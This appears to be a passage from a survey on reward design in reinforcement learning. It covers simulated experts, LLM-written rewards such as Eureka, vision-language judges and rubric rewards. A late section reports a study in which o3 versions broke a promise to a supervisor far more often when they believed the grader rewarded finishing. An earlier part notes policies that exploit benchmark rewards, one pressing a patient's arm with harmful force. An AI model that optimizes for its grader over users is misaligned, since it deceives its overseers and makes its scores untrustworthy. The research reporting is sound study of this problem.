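The case for simulated experts is still strong and broader than the reproducibility argument Akrour and colleagues made for APRIL. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues criticize the neglect of real human feedback but want simulated feedback to remain a core part of testing, because it allows many cheap experiments and fair comparisons between methods.

Using human judges instead of simulated experts can take a lot of time. Metcalf and colleagues collected about 280,000 judgments from a crowd to test one algorithm on three tasks. At four seconds each, that is more than 300 hours of work. A single judge per pair would have reduced this to about 6 hours, but the researchers could not then have measured how much people agree.

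Some experiments would be impossible with people, because no researcher could hire reliable and unreliable experts in exact proportions or be sure which were which. To find out when their algorithm can tell reliable experts from contrary ones, Hosseini and colleagues tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and contrary experts in a panel of ten, with 100 runs for each. At their default of 256 answers per expert, this comes to almost 17 million comparisons. The algorithm nearly always recovered the right reward if reliable experts outnumbered contrary ones, and generally learned its opposite if contrary experts outnumbered reliable ones. With equal numbers, the outcome was close to a coin toss.

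Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated experts are justified for developing methods and finding which parts matter, but warn that the final performance may not carry over to human judges. Researchers could therefore use simulated experts to narrow down the candidate methods, then have people compare the remaining few, including both older methods and their own.

Even this division of labor limits researchers to tasks with a coded reward. B-Pref's main measure divides an agent's return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward, so it cannot score a behavior that has no coded reward.

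## Rewards written or judged by AI models

Language models can now write reward code from a one-sentence task description, and vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can replace people in comparing pictures or clips of an agent. This makes it less clear whether a task has "no programmatic objective" because of the task itself or because people haven't put enough effort into coding one. However, many systems that write rewards first need a coded test of success.

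### How Eureka writes a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. The search works as follows.

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each function that runs.
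3. A coded measure of success scores the policies, and the program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
4. The language model receives that reward again, with a record of how the score and each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

A search has five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so GPT-4 wrote about 400 reward functions for each one. Let $A(R)$ be the policy that results from training on reward $R$, and let $F$ be the coded measure of success. Eureka looks for

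$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(A(R)).$$

$F$ is already a programmatic objective. On the robot-hand tasks it is 1 for success and 0 for failure, which is easy to code but hard to learn from because an untrained hand almost never succeeds. Eureka shapes a reward for tasks where code can already check for success.

On 24 of 29 tasks, its rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. When the language model received only the score in step 4, without the values of the separate terms, average performance on the nine general robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

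The resulting code is readable, but readers can still misunderstand it. One published example is a reward for turning an object in a robot's hand. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand received more reward for keeping its fingers away. A revision corrected this and introduced an "angular velocity penalty" for objects spinning at a speed $v$ above 0.5. The penalty is $0.2e^{-5(v-0.5)}$, so it shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.001 at 1.5. A reader would expect the opposite from its name. A search that selects rewards by their final score won't necessarily remove such a term.

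### Stronger searches, same kind of score

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes one of Eureka's strongest successors. Eureka passes on only the best reward from each round, whereas the new method gives a language model agent the full record of every attempt, including the failures, and lets it keep notes and decide what to look up before writing the next batch of rewards. Each method could test 128 rewards on each of ten two-handed tasks. The new method's best policies succeeded 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 79.2% for Eureka and between 64% and 74% for four other methods.

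Policies trained directly on the success test succeeded 1.4% of the time, so a task can lack a usable reward even when a program can check whether the agent has succeeded. Language models have become very good at supplying the missing reward. A better search also has less advantage when the task already provides a usable reward. In traffic-light control, where the agent gets feedback on delays at every step, all the methods ended at nearly the same level.

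The success test may still be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares reward-writing methods on 21 simulated tasks. It lists 12 methods that learn from training results, and in 9 of them the search has access to the benchmark's score. Two of the researchers also watched the trained agents. On humanoid robot walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the two researchers found all nine unnatural. Another agent scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

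Two raters from the research team judged whether agents had completed their tasks. Their judgments correlated well with the benchmark score on robot-arm tasks (0.78) but only weakly on humanoid tasks (0.26). Two raters are a small sample, but the team also wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backward or rock in place, and these earned similar rewards, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not just the search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agent, which reads only text, could not notice unnatural movement.

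### Searching without a score

Ma and colleagues also tried Eureka without the coded score, which measured speed. A person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and typed comments on its gait, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The researchers then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the work videos of this agent and the one from the ordinary search, in random order. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran a little more slowly, so the score did not capture what they liked.

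*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the backflip as an example of a behavior that most people recognize but that is hard to express in numbers. The team wanted an agent that would win races in the driving game while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, a filter kept five, and the team trained an agent on each of the five. A vision-language model compared the agents in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the comparisons into a ranking. One of the researchers then watched the top-ranked agent and typed comments for the next round.

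The team repeated this ten times. All the final agents stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. A few comments from someone who knew what the team wanted therefore made the method much more reliable.

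The vision-language model agreed with experienced players on 63% of pairs when it had only video, as the players did, and on 74% when it also had recorded data about each car. The players agreed with each other on 79%. The team also taught agents to race in reverse and to drift, with one run each, and judged the results by watching them, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with the backflip.

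*RDA* (2026) also replaces the person's comments, using a vision-language model that divides the instruction into subtasks, examines images of the trained agent and suggests how to revise the reward. Agents trained on these rewards succeeded at least as often as those trained on human-written or Eureka rewards, and they followed their instructions better. In the 21-task comparison, an improved version of this method ranked second of eight without access to the benchmark score during its search. A coded score is therefore no longer essential for finding a good reward, although the researchers still needed one to rank the methods.

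In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the language model writes both the reward and the measure of success. This removes the last piece of hand-written code, but a single error can now affect both. If the model treats "drive smoothly" as "drive slowly", a slow agent will score highly and nothing in the system will reveal the mistake.

### A vision-language model as the judge

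Other researchers keep the 2017 loop and replace only the judge. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used the following procedure.

1. The agent acts, and the program stores images of what happens.
2. The program draws two images at random and asks a vision-language model to describe how well each one achieves a goal stated in a sentence.
3. A second prompt turns the description into an answer: the first image, the second, or no difference. The program discards pairs with no difference.
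4. The program fits a reward model to the answers with the same loss as in 2017, and the agent trains on it.

The team tested this on seven simulated tasks and compared the judge with a simulated expert that answered using the coded reward. Agents trained on the vision-language model's answers did as well or better on six tasks and worse on folding a cloth. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the coded reward also gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. Asking the model for comparisons worked better on every task than asking it to score each image from 0 to 1. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran the method and got similar results on two tasks and lower ones on a soccer task.

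These tasks are very different from the backflip. The method compares single images, which can't show whether an upside-down robot is flipping or falling. The goals were also easy to program. For the cube, the model was told to "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole", which a programmer with access to the simulator could write in one line of code. The experiment shows that a model can judge pictures against a stated objective, as the 2017 contractors did when given written instructions, but it doesn't show that the model can supply an objective nobody has stated.

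More recent judges can assess movement. The model in *CoRe* (2026) compares videos and can label two clips incomparable. *RoboReward* (2026) presents a judge trained specifically on robot tasks. It was the most accurate of 22 models on real-robot recordings, ahead of much larger general-purpose ones. Judges that were more accurate on these recordings also led to better robot learning. Measuring accuracy required answers that people had checked.

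### Rubrics and imagined choices

Language models have a similar problem with text. A program can check a sum against an answer key, but there is no single correct reply to someone who asks about chest pain. A rubric breaks the quality of a reply into a checklist, and another language model checks each item. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

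$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A reply that advises urgent care in plain language but doesn't ask about other symptoms earns 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7. A computer can then score any number of replies, but someone first has to choose the points, which here make advising urgent care count as much as the other two items together.

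Comparisons are one way to set such weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses them for control tasks in which trying out a policy is slow or dangerous. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable quantities. For pandemic rules, these might be the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then invents outcomes by drawing a random total for each quantity, without running any policy, and a judge compares them.

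For example, the judge may prefer an outcome with 10 units of critical illness and 5 of lockdown to one with 20 and 2. If a unit of illness costs $a$ and a unit of lockdown costs $b$, then

$$10a + 5b < 20a + 2b, \quad \text{so} \quad a > 0.3b.$$

Each answer rules out some weightings. The comparisons therefore have a narrower role than in 2017, because they determine only the weights of factors that the language models have already supplied.

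A simulated expert with a hidden reward or a language model that had read a description of the objective made these comparisons, not people. For an insulin-dosing task that prioritizes health, the researchers measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of 500 trajectories matched the hidden reward's, on a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| What the language model received | It wrote the reward directly | It judged comparisons |
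|---|---|---|
| A description that a careful person might write | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| A very detailed description based on the reward's code | 0.21 | 0.84 |

These are averages of three runs, and the results for directly written rewards varied widely. On one traffic objective, comparisons based on the more realistic description did worse than writing the reward directly. Still, the insulin result suggests that Wilson and colleagues' argument for comparisons also applies to language models, because the model was much better at using a description to judge outcomes than at turning the same description into code.

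The experiment doesn't show that people could supply what the method needs. A language model wrote even the "realistic" descriptions from a summary of the hidden reward, so those descriptions were based on an objective that somebody had already coded. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

### When the learner knows about its grader

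Unlike a robot that gets a high score by flailing, a language model may have learned that a grader evaluates its work, and may adapt its behavior to what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for helping users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership prefers by changing what a model believes about each. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

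The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also favored the grader's preferences more over those of users or leadership. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

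The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the models hadn't received the safety training that normally precedes a release. The documents described an automated code grader, so the study doesn't show that learning from comparisons has the same effect. But it identifies a risk for any automated judge, including one that applies a rubric. High scores can't show whether a model has learned the task or learned about the judge, and more training may make the latter more likely.

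### Where the human judgment went

A vision-language model with a one-sentence prompt can count as a programmatic objective, since it can compute rewards without a person. On this view, nearly every task that people can describe now has a programmatic objective, and the backflip lacked one in 2017 only because such models didn't exist yet. The opposing view is that people still define the objective, now through prompts, rubrics and the data used to train judges.

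| System | What people supplied | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Eureka with a score | Task description, simulator code and measure of success | The same measure of success |
| Ma and colleagues, Eureka with comments | Comments on how the robot ran | Preferences of 20 viewers |
| Ma and colleagues, Gran Turismo | A one-sentence goal, carefully named variables and comments in each round | Race positions and coded limits on collisions and time off the track |
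| Wang and colleagues, RL-VLM-F | A one-sentence goal and, for three tasks, images with the robot removed | Coded reward or success rate |

The first view is right about labor. Christiano and colleagues needed 900 comparisons for a backflip, while the racing team needed one set of comments per round. But a prompt produces a reward for almost anything, and the second view is right that only someone who knows what the prompt's author meant can tell whether it is the right reward. In the 21-task comparison, a vision-language model kept scoring clips whose camera angle hid the outcome, until people looked at the clips and rendered them again from a better angle.

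Whether a task is uncoded therefore depends mostly on the available tools and how much error people will accept, so a task can stop being uncoded without changing. But no model, however capable, can write a reward that fits majority preferences that run in a circle. And if the recordings don't show how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, neither a person nor a model can judge the pressure from them. Adding a force sensor solves that problem, and a programmer can then write the limit in a single line.
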